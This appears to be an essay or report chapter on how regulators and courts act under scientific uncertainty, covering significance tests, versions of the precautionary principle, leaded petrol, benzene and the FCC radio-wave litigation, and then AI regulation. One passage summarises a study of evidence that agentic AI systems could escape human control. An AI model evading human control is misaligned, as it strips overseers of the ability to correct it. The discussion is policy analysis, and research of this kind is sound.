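Scientists usually call a result *statistically significant* if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that the harm is 95% likely to be real, or that regulators should act on significant results and ignore the rest, though people often read it that way.

The significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no harm. The 31% calculated earlier for the heart tumours in the Japanese and Korean rats is a figure of this kind. It doesn't mean there is a 31% chance that exposure is harmless. To get the probability of harm, one also has to know how likely the harm was before the study and how good the study was at detecting it.

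If 100 of 1,000 suspected products are harmful and studies detect half of the real harms, the studies will give significant results for 50 harmful products and, by chance, for 45 of the 900 harmless ones. A significant result therefore raises the probability of harm from 10% to 53%. Of the 905 products without a significant result, 50 (5.5%) are harmful.

If the threshold C/H is 20%, a regulator who acts only on significant results will make the right decision. But if the harm is 50 times the cost of the rule, the threshold is 2%, and she should restrict even the products whose studies found nothing significant. If the harm is only one and a half times the cost, the threshold is 67%, and a significant result isn't enough. The 5% significance level is the same in all these cases because it doesn't depend on the size of the harm or the cost of the rule.

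### Can scientists leave the stakes to others?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists themselves have to consider how bad a mistake would be. No amount of evidence completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and worse mistakes call for stronger evidence. People rightly want stronger evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of error in going beyond the evidence. Steel explains in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that it is a classic challenge to the ideal of value-free science.

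Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. The same finding may bear on several decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of proof would suit them all. According to Steel, the most common objection to Rudner is closely related, namely that he treats accepting a hypothesis as if it meant acting on it. Under Jeffrey's division of labour, scientists would supply p in the formula and politicians would supply C and H.

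Rudner had anticipated this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that 10% is the right figure. Heather Douglas raised a more serious, practical difficulty in 2000, pointing out that researchers make judgements long before they reach a conclusion, for instance when they decide whether a borderline growth on a slide of rat liver is a tumour. Counting more of the doubtful cases as tumours raises the risk of a false alarm and lowers the risk of missing a harm. The WHO's reviewers faced a similar choice when they decided which studies of oxidative stress to keep. Such choices shape the evidence before anyone uses it to estimate a probability.

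Jeffrey's arrangement is still worth aiming for. Researchers can show how their results change under a stricter and a looser rule, so that officials can see the choice and make it themselves. Steel adds that anyone who gives up the value-free ideal needs another way to tell legitimate uses of values from illegitimate ones. Without one, a company could interpret every ambiguous slide in its own favour and cite Rudner as justification.

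### Three versions of the precautionary principle

Governments seldom write a number such as C/H into law. Many have instead adopted some version of the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is not by itself a reason to delay protection. Three influential versions differ in what triggers them, what they call for, and who bears the burden of proof. The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is an agreement between governments. The *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), from the American environmental health network SEHN, contains a statement by 32 activists, scholars, scientists and officials whom the network had brought together. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is guidance on how the Commission, the EU's executive, intends to apply the principle.

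| Version | Trigger | Action | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 1992 | Threats of serious or irreversible damage | Do not use a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Not mentioned |
| SEHN, 1998 | Threats of harm to health or the environment | Take precautionary measures, after examining all alternatives | On whoever proposes the activity |
| European Commission, 2000 | Possible harm that a scientific evaluation has identified but cannot measure with enough certainty | Anything from a research project to a ban, in proportion to the chosen level of protection | On producers where products need approval in advance; otherwise case by case |

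The Rio wording is weaker than it sounds because it rules out only one excuse for delay, a lack of full scientific certainty. A government could still comply while refusing to act because a measure cost too much. In terms of the formula, the wording requires only that the threshold be lower than certainty.

The Wingspread statement drops the words "serious or irreversible" and "cost-effective" and moves the burden of proof to the proponent of an activity. Sunstein observes that the effect of this shift depends on what the proponent has to prove. SEHN's announcement calls on those responsible for an activity to "vouch for its harmlessness". Taken literally, this would require them to prove that the activity is perfectly safe, which nobody could do.

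The European Commission's version is the most usable because it describes a procedure. Officials begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible and record what remains uncertain. They should consider minority views held by credible scientists. They then compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and may rightly decide to do nothing. The Commission calls the choice of an acceptable risk "eminently political", much as Jeffrey would have.

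The Commission is more cautious than the Wingspread group about shifting the burden of proof. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must show that their products are safe before they can sell them. For most other goods, consumers must prove the danger, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary. The Commission may shift the burden to the producer in a particular case, but says this "cannot be made a general rule".

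The Commission's approach is weakest on repeal. It wants precautionary measures to be provisional, but their end depends on scientific progress rather than a fixed date. They stay in force while the data are inconclusive and the risk seems too high. The Commission requires continued research and regular review, and it doesn't accept a lack of money as an excuse for long delays. But the evidence on radio waves has been inconclusive for decades, and a provisional rule on these terms could easily have lasted as long. In the worked example, such a rule would have done worse than waiting.

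### Does the strong version forbid everything?

Sunstein accepts the Rio wording, which he considers a truism, though a useful one. In a survey he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until its dangers were certain. He objects to a strong version of the precautionary principle that requires regulation whenever a risk to health, safety or the environment is scientifically plausible, even if the evidence is speculative and the rule is expensive.

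He argues that this version cannot guide anyone, because regulation creates plausible risks too, so the principle forbids both having a rule and not having one. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but keeps good ones from people who might die without them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal and add to global warming. A strict limit on arsenic in drinking water could drive small water companies out of business, leaving their customers to dig wells with even more arsenic in them.

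Sunstein also explains why people fail to notice this. They worry more about losing what they have than about missing out on a benefit, they tend to assume nature is harmless, and they fear dangers that come easily to mind. So they see the risk of the new drug or the reactor and overlook the risk of doing without it.

Sunstein's argument is sound against the strong version of the principle. It doesn't refute the formula, because C includes any harm the rule itself does, or the Commission's version, which requires officials to compare acting with not acting. Few laws contain the strong version in such a pure form, although Sunstein thinks many of the principle's most enthusiastic supporters believe in it.

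One reply is to apply the precautionary principle only when the evidence of harm meets a minimum standard. Steel shows that this fails, because the evidence that the precaution itself causes harm may meet the same standard. Another reply is to consider only the danger that prompted the decision. On this view, a surgeon who gives antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel rejects this too, since a sensible policy on antibiotics has to take resistance into account.

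Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher, defends a narrower principle based on *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As Steel sets it out, Gardiner would apply it only when

- nobody knows anything about the probabilities,
- the precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe,
- it costs very little, and
- every alternative might end in catastrophe.

Under these conditions Sunstein's problem disappears, because the precaution has no serious downside. But almost any sensible method would recommend a precaution that is certain to avert disaster with little sacrifice, so the case gives little help once the precaution has serious downsides or might not work. Gardiner meant it as a core from which a fuller account could grow. *There is no core to precaution* rejects this view, arguing from the practices of navigators that no single decision rule can capture what being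 careful involves. Others have taken up Gardiner's idea, and Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, find growing support for a principle reserved for possible catastrophes.

Steel's own solution is to make proportionality precise by dividing it into two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against that precaution. *Efficiency* means choosing the cheapest of the precautions that pass this test. For example, the version "if there is some scientific evidence that an activity could cause a catastrophe, ban it" would ban nuclear power because of possible meltdowns. But if a ban led to more coal use, there would be some scientific evidence that the ban could contribute to a climate catastrophe, so this version could not justify the ban. Stricter safety rules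 for reactors might pass, as long as they didn't make nuclear power so expensive that coal replaced it.

Steel's approach answers the charge of incoherence better than Gardiner's restriction does, because it also works when precautions are costly. Steel leaves the amount of evidence a regulator should require to the details of each case, and asks only that the regulator avoid any standard under which scientific uncertainty could delay action indefinitely.

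Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence a restriction. The formula gives much the same result. A warning usually imposes a far smaller burden than a ban, so it can be justified at a lower probability of harm, provided that people act on it.

### How often is precaution a false alarm?

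Critics of precaution often predict that it will produce many rules against harmless things. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner tested this prediction on 88 cases that other writers had presented as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had imposed some measure and later evidence gave "high confidence", or at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist.

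Only four cases qualified. Hansen and Tickner classified 28 of the others as real risks and 32 as unsettled, including mobile phones. In 11 cases there had been an alarm but no regulation. In 7, the critics had looked at only one of several dangers. The remaining 6 involved a trade-off between risks. Nitrites in cured meat, for example, can form cancer-causing compounds but also prevent botulism.

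The four false alarms differ greatly. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a blight to return in full force. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that had caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists later concluded that it does not have this effect in people. The government also delayed food irradiation, which kills bacteria. In 1968 it withdrew permission for irradiated bacon after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young. It did not allow irradiated spices until 1983.

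The fourth, the swine flu campaign of 1976, is the most instructive. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one died. President Gerald Ford decided to "gamble on the side of caution" and vaccinate the whole population, at a cost of $135 million for the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and by mid-December, after 40 million vaccinations, officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was several times more common among the vaccinated, and the government stopped the campaign.

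Ford's choice was not foolish given the information available. The 1957 flu pandemic had cost the country $7 billion, and the 1968 pandemic $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented losses on that scale, C/H was between 2% and 3.5%, and many experts thought an epidemic was much more likely than that. Even if the vaccine had prevented only half the losses, a 7% chance of an epidemic would have been enough to justify the program.

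But one of the government's advisers proposed another option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until the flu reappeared. The minutes record no real discussion of his idea, although some officials apparently considered it during a break and decided that distribution would take too long. Their concern was reasonable, since in 1957 the flu had arrived before most of the vaccine was used. Still, nobody can undo an injection, so a mass campaign is like a provisional rule that can't be repealed. That should have counted in favour of waiting, particularly after a British trial in which four of six volunteers deliberately infected with the virus had only minor symptoms.

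Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their review shows that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, but it can't show how often precaution goes wrong. The 88 cases come from books and articles by people making an argument, and nobody knows how many precautionary rules those writers left out. Among the settled cases, 28 were real risks and 4 were false alarms, so one in eight was false. That is a larger share than 4 in 88, but still a small minority.

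Their definition also keeps the number of mistakes low. It requires strong evidence of safety before a rule can count as a mistake, so unsettled cases are left out of the count, which favours precaution. It also leaves out harm done by alarm without regulation, such as the fall in British vaccination rates after a small study suggested a link between the measles vaccine and autism. And a rule against a real risk may still do more harm than good. The review counts DDT as a real risk, but critics of the restrictions on it complain mainly that they led to more malaria. Tickner is not a neutral judge, because he helped draw up the Wingspread statement. But he and Hansen publish their full list and acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

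They suggest that false alarms do less lasting damage than missed harms because governments can correct them quickly. The swine flu campaign ended within a year, but American regulators took 15 years to change their minds about irradiation, even for spices. The two authors make a stronger case for building re-evaluation into every decision from the start. They think more research beforehand would not have prevented any of the four mistakes. Later research did correct the mistake about saccharin.

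### When nobody can state the probability

A regulator can use the threshold C/H only if someone can estimate p, but a rough range is often enough. If experts put the chance of harm between 5% and 40%, a rule with a threshold of 1% is worth having under every estimate, and one with a threshold of 60% is not worth having under any. The decision is harder when the threshold lies inside the range, because it then depends on which expert is right.

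McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, finds this problem in proposals to protect AI systems that may be sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences. Estimates of the chance that a system is sentient are too uncertain to show which side of a threshold it falls on. Another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, avoids naming a figure and asks whether the chance would be "irresponsible to ignore". But two people who disagree about the chance will also disagree about whether ignoring it would be irresponsible.

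A regulator can sometimes avoid the dispute by choosing a cheaper measure. Suppose the full rule costs 1 and averts 5 in harm, which gives a threshold of 20%, and the experts' estimates fall on both sides of it. A lighter rule that costs 0.1 and averts 2.5 has a threshold of 4%. If that is below every expert's estimate, even the most sceptical expert should support the lighter rule.

Decision theorists have also devised rules that need no probabilities, but the rules conflict. Suppose a regulation costs 6 and would prevent a loss of 10 if the harm is real. Under *maximin*, the regulator picks the option with the least bad worst case, so she regulates, because a certain loss of 6 is better than a possible loss of 10. Under *minimax regret*, she picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, so she does not regulate. If she regulates and the harm is not real, her regret is 6. If she does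 nothing and the harm is real, her regret is only 4, because she loses 10 when she could have lost 6.

In a simple choice like this one, both rules amount to assuming a probability. Under maximin, the regulator adopts the regulation whenever C is less than H, as though the harm were certain. Under minimax regret, the regulator adopts it whenever C is less than half of H, as though the chance of harm were 50%. Neither figure comes from evidence, so a regulator who uses one of these rules because nobody knows p has in effect picked a value for p without defending it.

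Many philosophers therefore rely on *plausibility* instead. A danger must be at least minimally plausible before it justifies measures, because precaution should not extend to what Hopster calls "any dreamed-up catastrophe". Henry Shue calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". It rules out fantasies but is little help in deciding how to treat the dangers that remain.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) define "plausible" more precisely in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rated experiments on abilities and tendencies that might let AI systems escape human control. For each experiment, three raters asked whether it measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. A serious failure on any of these made the result "speculative". Lesser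 doubts made it "weakly plausible" or, if the experiment had found evidence against the property, "weakly implausible". Only a result with few such doubts could be "highly" plausible or implausible.

Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control to be "weakly plausible" overall. They stress that this rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability, so it doesn't mean that the danger is unlikely. Nobody can therefore compare the rating with C/H. A harm with a 2% chance of being real and one with a 60% chance could both be weakly plausible if the experiments on each were equally artificial. The rating can show where better experiments would help most, so the researchers recommend steady investment in testing rather than dismissal or alarm.

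They also argue that regulators should not demand equally strong evidence for every type of risk. For the most dangerous abilities, a realistic test might itself be too dangerous to run, and the evidence may never be as strong as it is for simpler harms. But if regulators ask for less evidence because little exists, the least testable fears will need the least evidence to justify a rule, and the anti-paranoia requirement will have little effect.

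The worked example suggests how to avoid the trap. Being hard to study doesn't lower a harm's threshold, because C/H depends only on what the rule costs and the harm it would avert. But waiting was attractive in the example only because a study would settle the question within a year. When no safe experiment can settle it, the regulator gains less by waiting and has to decide on the evidence she already has.

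## How much proof do courts ask of a regulator?

A regulator who decides on the evidence she has may have to defend her decision in court. A company may sue if she restricts its product, and campaigners may sue if she doesn't. The judges then have to decide how much evidence the law required of her and how fully she had to explain her reasons.

### Leaded petrol

In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages, to an average of half a gram per gallon by 1979. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Makers of lead additives, led by the Ethyl Corporation, argued that the EPA first had to prove that lead from exhausts had harmed people. Such proof was nearly impossible to get, because people also took in lead from food, water and old paint.

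The EPA's evidence was incomplete. Blood tests had found high levels of lead in many city children, and population studies suggested that some of that lead came from the air. Researchers also suspected that children were swallowing exhaust lead that had settled in dust, but nobody had proved it.

In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the EPA's limits on lead in gasoline by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that to endanger people is to put them at risk, so the EPA could act before anyone was hurt. He would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" where a law is meant to prevent harm and the science is unsettled. The agency could rely on many inconclusive studies that pointed the same way, but it could not rely on a guess.

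Wright also held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can justify a rule. This is close to the basic threshold formula, which multiplies p by H.

Two judges in the majority disagreed about how closely a court should study the science. David Bazelon thought that judges without technical training should focus on whether the agency's procedure was fair and open. Harold Leventhal replied that judges must learn enough of the science to tell whether the agency's reasoning is coherent.

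Americans' blood lead levels fell steeply in the late 1970s as refiners put less lead in gasoline, so the EPA's decision to restrict it looks wise in hindsight. The decision would have been just as lawful if lead from exhausts had turned out to be harmless, because the judges assessed the decision on what the agency knew at the time.

### Benzene and "significant risk"

Four years later the Supreme Court struck down a rule on benzene, a chemical known to cause leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, had lowered the limit from 10 parts per million of air to 1. OSHA had little direct evidence that benzene caused leukaemia at 10 parts per million. Its policy was to assume that no dose of a carcinogen is safe and to set the lowest limit that industry could meet.

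Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the leading opinion in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980) for four of the five justices who voted against the rule. He read the workplace safety law as requiring OSHA to find first that workers faced a *significant risk* under the old limit. The agency, he held, had to prove that such a risk was more likely than not.

Stevens wrote that if one drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour that was 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, he wrote, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and try to reduce it. OSHA has since used one in a thousand as a rough benchmark, although Stevens said his test was no "mathematical straitjacket".

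The risks in his examples are closer than they look, because one is the risk of a single drink and the other is the risk of a habit. Someone who drank four glasses a day for 70 years would have about 100,000 drinks, and a total risk of about 1 in 10,000. That is a tenth of the benzene risk, although the risk of a single drink is only a millionth of it. If all 227 million Americans of 1980 had drunk that much, about 330 a year would have died from it. How significant a risk looks can therefore depend on whether the agency states it per exposure, per lifetime or for the whole country.

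Stevens's test is hardest to pass when nobody knows whether a hazard exists. Suppose a chemical has a 10% chance of being harmful and, if harmful, kills one in 100 exposed workers. The average risk to each worker is one in a thousand, the same as in the benzene example. But there is a 90% chance that the chemical is harmless, so the agency could not show that a significant risk was more likely than not. Under Wright's approach, a severe enough harm could make up for the low probability.

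Stevens softened the test by letting OSHA use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and err on the side of too much protection. This helps an agency that knows a chemical causes cancer at high doses and has to estimate the risk at low ones, but is less useful when the agency has yet to establish the hazard.

OSHA then quantified the risk of benzene and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987. The Court's demand led to an estimate that others could check, but it left workers under the old limit for years.

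The two decisions interpret different laws, so the benzene ruling did not overturn *Ethyl*. Congress had endorsed Wright's approach in 1977, when it amended the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that may "reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. How much proof an American agency needs depends largely on the wording of the statute it is applying.

### The European position

In 1998 the European Union banned farmers from adding four antibiotics to animal feed to speed up growth. One was virginiamycin, made by Pfizer. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people, so that related medicines would stop working. The EU's scientific committee on animal feed had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had first raised the concern.

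Pfizer challenged the ban and lost in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The EU's Court of First Instance held that authorities may act before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning one based on conjecture without scientific support. Before acting, they must have experts assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow.

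The court left the choice to politicians across the wide range of evidence between conjecture and full proof, but it was stricter about how they choose. The EU's institutions could depart from their committee's advice only if they gave reasons of at least the same scientific standard as the advice. A government that overrules its scientists therefore has to answer them in detail, whether it wants more protection than they recommend or less.

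### What the end of *Chevron* changed

For 40 years American courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law, a practice known as *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a law means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, and Congress can expressly leave a term for the agency to define.

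If the leaded petrol case arose today, judges would not have to defer to the EPA on whether "endanger" includes a risk of harm. Whether lead from exhausts puts children at risk is a question of fact, and the Court did not change how judges review those questions. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions, still requires judges to defer to an agency's findings of fact and its policy choices.

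Questions of fact and questions of law are often hard to separate. To find a "significant risk", an agency has to estimate the risk, which is a question of fact. It then has to decide whether the risk is large enough to count, which depends partly on what the law means by "significant". A judge who defines the word narrowly can strike down a rule without disputing any of the evidence.

The Court reinforced deference to agencies' judgement calls in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about environmental reviews. It told judges to accept an agency's choices about how broadly and deeply to study a project's effects if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". The FCC repeats the phrase in *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026), a draft order that is also relevant to the radio-wave limits.

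### When an agency declines to act

Courts are even more lenient when an agency decides not to make a rule, because agencies have to choose how to use their limited staff and money. But the agency must still give a reason that fits the law. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the EPA defended its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars by pointing to scientific uncertainty. The Supreme Court held that uncertainty was an excuse only if it was so profound that the EPA could not form a reasoned judgement, in which case the agency had to say so.

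The evidence on radio waves is much weaker than the evidence on climate change, so *Environmental Health Trust v. FCC* (2021) was a harder test of the same duty. In 1996 Congress gave the FCC 180 days to make rules on radio emissions, and the FCC adopted limits designed to prevent heating. By March 2013 wireless devices were everywhere, engineers had revised one of the standards behind the limits, and IARC had classified radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic". That month the FCC opened an inquiry into whether the limits were still adequate, especially for children. It also asked about how it tested phones, what it should tell the public, and whether to require extra precautions for devices that already met the limits.

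In December 2019 the US Federal Communications Commission closed its inquiry into its limits on radiofrequency exposure without changing them. Environmental Health Trust, Children's Health Defense and others sued, and in August 2021 the D.C. Circuit ruled partly in their favour by two votes to one.

The challengers had cited studies of harms other than cancer, including damage to sperm and effects on memory. About 200 people had written to the FCC about symptoms that they or their relatives blamed on radio waves. The FCC defended itself mainly with three statements from the FDA. The FDA had written on a web page that the weight of the evidence "has not linked cell phones with any health problems". In 2018 one of its directors said that the evidence as a whole did not support the claim that exposure at or below the limits harms people. In 2019 he wrote a letter about the American rat study,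 which dealt only with cancer.

Judge Robert Wilkins, writing for the majority, objected that the FDA had stated conclusions without explaining how it reached them. He compared those conclusions to the agriculture secretary's two-sentence dismissal of a study in an earlier case about the deliberate injuring of show horses. The FCC could adopt another agency's reasons, but the FDA had given none.

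The FCC also argued that no health agency had called for stricter limits. Wilkins answered that no one can tell from an agency's silence whether it has looked at the evidence. Nobody had proposed a workable new limit backed by rigorous data, either. That might have been a good enough defense if the inquiry had been only about the limits, but the FCC could have given the public more information or required extra precautions without a new limit.

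The court rejected several other conclusions because they depended on the same unexplained premise. The FCC tests phones on a mannequin and allows a gap of up to 2.5 centimetres between phone and body. It had defended the gap by citing the safety margin in its limits, but that defence works only if the limits are safe. The American Academy of Pediatrics had asked for limits that take account of children and pregnant women, and the FCC had answered with another unexplained sentence from the FDA. The FCC had also not discussed the effects of long-term exposure or of newer technology such as 5G.

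The FCC had said nothing about the environment. The Department of the Interior had written that it was concerned about the effect of phone masts on migratory birds, and had called the heating standard "nearly 30 years out of date". Wilkins accepted that the FCC might find the evidence too weak to justify a change, but said it could not ignore the department's view.

The judges did not decide whether radio waves harm children, memory or birds. They left the limits in force and ordered the FCC to explain why it was keeping them, noting that there might be good reasons. People often misreport the ruling. For example, Despathy (2026) wrote in a comment to a committee of Vermont legislators that the court had ordered the FCC to reassess its limits because of the amount of evidence showing harm.

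### Why the FCC won on cancer

The FCC won the cancer part of the case, although the challengers arguably had their best evidence there. It had declined to apply the results of the American rat study to people because the radio waves reached the animals' whole bodies, the doses were higher than the rules allow for people, the exposure lasted longer, and the signals came from older kinds of phone. It also cited ICNIRP's detailed critique of that study and the Italian one.

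The challengers replied that IARC would have moved radio waves up to "probably carcinogenic" if the two studies had appeared in time. The D.C. Circuit called this speculative. It criticised the FCC for never mentioning that IARC had classified radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic", but did not think this classification contradicted the FCC's conclusion.

The court did not require the FCC's reasons to be the best reading of the science. All four reasons concerned the American study, and the one about high doses would be a poor answer to the Italian study, in which tumours increased at a dose barely above the public limit. The FCC had only ICNIRP's critique to rely on for that study. Four short reasons and one good reference were enough for the FCC to win on cancer, but it offered nothing comparable on other harms. The split result therefore doesn't mean that other harms are more likely than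 cancer.

### The dissent

Judge Karen Henderson would have ruled for the FCC on every point. She complained that the majority had relied on five articles, all of them tentative, from a record of more than 10,500 pages. One article reviewed studies of human behaviour and listed 31 that found no significant effect and 20 that did. At least four of those 20 found an improvement. The Interior Department had conceded that nobody had done independent field studies in North America on migratory birds and radiation from masts.

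Henderson also discounted the review in which 93 of 100 experiments found oxidative stress. The review had discussed ICNIRP's limit of 2 W/kg, which she described as significantly higher than the American limits. That description is misleading, because 2 W/kg is only ICNIRP's limit for small parts of the body, and its whole-body limit matches the American one. Her stronger objection was that the count doesn't establish how many of the experiments used doses below the limits.

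Henderson's better argument was about expertise. Congress made the FDA responsible for protecting the public from radiation given off by electronic products, while the FCC has always said that it is not a health agency. In March 2019 the FCC asked the FDA whether the limits should change, and the FDA answered a month later. "What was the Commission supposed to do?" Henderson asked, since it could not force the FDA to write a longer answer.

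Wilkins replied that the FCC had to find an explanation elsewhere or write its own. This is a lot to ask of an agency without its own health scientists, but if a regulator could rely on another agency's bare conclusion, neither agency would ever have to answer the evidence. Wilkins added that Henderson's own discussion of the studies would probably have been enough if the FCC had written it and had described the evidence fairly. Her discussion is only a few pages long, so the duty is not heavy.

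### What the FCC has done since

Five years after the ruling, the FCC still had not provided the explanation. In April 2026 Environmental Health Trust asked it to comply, according to *Feds Pressed On RFK Jr.'s Call To Study Cell Emission Risks* (Dreid, 2026). In May the group joined Children's Health Defense and others in asking a federal court for a writ of mandamus, an order that compels an official to perform a duty, according to an announcement quoted by Despathy. American courts grant such writs for delay only in egregious cases. Under a 1984 precedent, also from a case against the FCC, judges tolerate delay less readily when people's health is at stake, but the 2021 ruling set no deadline.

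The draft order of September 2026 changes the legal basis of the limits but not their level. The FCC originally adopted the limits to meet its duties under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. Under the new rules, most wireless sites no longer count as major federal actions. That could have raised doubts about whether the limits still applied to those sites, so the FCC confirmed that the limits apply to every facility and based them on its general powers over radio as well. An operator whose site would expose people above the limits must still prepare an environmental assessment.

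Most of the comments on this subject called for stricter or broader limits. One, from Theodora Scarato, a challenger in the 2021 case, asked for the reasoned explanation the court had ordered. The FCC recorded her request in a footnote and ruled that substantive changes to the limits were outside the scope of the proceeding. That ruling doesn't answer her request, because the FCC doesn't have to change the limits to explain why it is keeping them.

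The FCC adopted the new environmental rules in September and expects them to remove about 13,262 large sites a year from environmental review, according to Gayed (2026), in *The FCC Just Erased Environmental Review for Most New Cell Sites*. The final rules, published on 17 November, keep the exposure limits. They are due to take effect on 17 December, but several core provisions must wait until the White House budget office approves their paperwork.

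The FCC may also find it harder to rely on the FDA again, because federal health officials took down web pages about phone radiation in 2026. The health department's new request for evidence could eventually provide the missing explanation, or reasons to change the limits.

### What an AI regulator would have to show

An American agency that wanted to restrict an AI system would first need a law that covers such systems. Under *Loper Bright*, judges would decide, without deferring to the agency, whether a law written for consumer goods or telephone networks extends to an AI model. If they decided it did not, the agency would lose even with excellent evidence of harm.

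The wording of the law would also affect how much proof the agency needs. Suppose a model might help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and the agency estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a resulting pandemic that would kill 10 million people, for an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. Under a law worded in terms of endangering the public, as the Clean Air Act is, the agency could argue that the severity of the harm makes up for its low probability. It could also combine laboratory tests, expert judgement and small studies of *uplift*, which is how much more a person achieves at a harmful task with an AI system than without it.

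Under a law that requires a "significant risk", the developer could divide the 100 deaths by the world's population. Each person's risk would then be about 1 in 80 million a year, or 1 in a million over 80 years. That is a thousandth of the risk in Stevens's benzene example. Stevens designed his test for a substance that harms workers one at a time. Legislators who reuse "significant risk" for AI should say whether they mean the risk to each person or to society as a whole.

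An EU institution would need a scientific assessment of the danger before it acted. Under *Pfizer*, a scenario that nobody had tried to test would probably be too hypothetical to justify action. The experiments that led Uuk and colleagues to rate loss of control as "weakly plausible" are more than conjecture, but the developer could still argue that a ban was disproportionate to that evidence. If the institution's own advisers thought the model safe, it would have to answer them with equally rigorous scientific reasoning if it still wanted to act.

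An agency that declined to restrict the model would face a lighter test. If it had never opened an inquiry or received a petition, there might be no decision for a court to review. If it rejected a petition or closed an inquiry, it would have to address any serious evidence against the main premise of its decision. It could adopt a testing institute's findings if the institute had explained its reasoning, but it could not rely on the institute's silence or on a developer's unsupported assurance that the model was safe.

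The agency would also have to address each kind of harm separately. The FCC's answer on cancer did not cover effects on memory or children, and a good answer on pathogens would not cover children who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. If the agency had approved an earlier model, it would need to explain why its reasons still held for a more capable one.

OSHA's stricter benzene limit was void after the agency lost in court, but when the FCC lost, its old limits stayed in force and it went on using them for years without giving the explanation it owed. Lawsuits therefore protect better against false alarms than against missed harms.

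The difference would matter more for AI, because models change quickly. The FCC took more than six years to close its inquiry, and the court took almost two more to rule. Legislators who want an answer while the model is still in use would have to set a deadline in the law and specify what happens if the agency misses it.

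## Can disputed science support a lawsuit or a warning label?

People who think a product has hurt them can sue the company that made it without waiting for a regulator to act. In an American civil case over an injury, the plaintiff must usually prove both *general causation*, which means that the product can cause this kind of harm, and *specific causation*, which means that it caused hers. She must show that each is more likely than not to be true.

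That threshold is the same whatever the stakes. A regulator may act on a 10% chance of a severe harm if the rule is cheap enough, but a plaintiff whose claim is only 10% likely to be true loses the case.

### How a judge filters experts

Most plaintiffs need expert witnesses to prove causation, and the judge decides whether the jury may hear them. For much of the twentieth century, judges asked only whether other scientists generally accepted the expert's method. The Supreme Court replaced that test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning sickness drug caused birth defects. Under *Daubert*, the judge must check that the method is reliable. She may ask whether anyone has tested it, whether it has passed peer review, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether scientists accept it.

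Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires an expert to have enough data and a reliable method, and to apply the method reliably to the case. Some judges had left jurors to weigh gaps in an expert's reasoning. A December 2023 amendment makes clear that the side offering the expert must first persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements.

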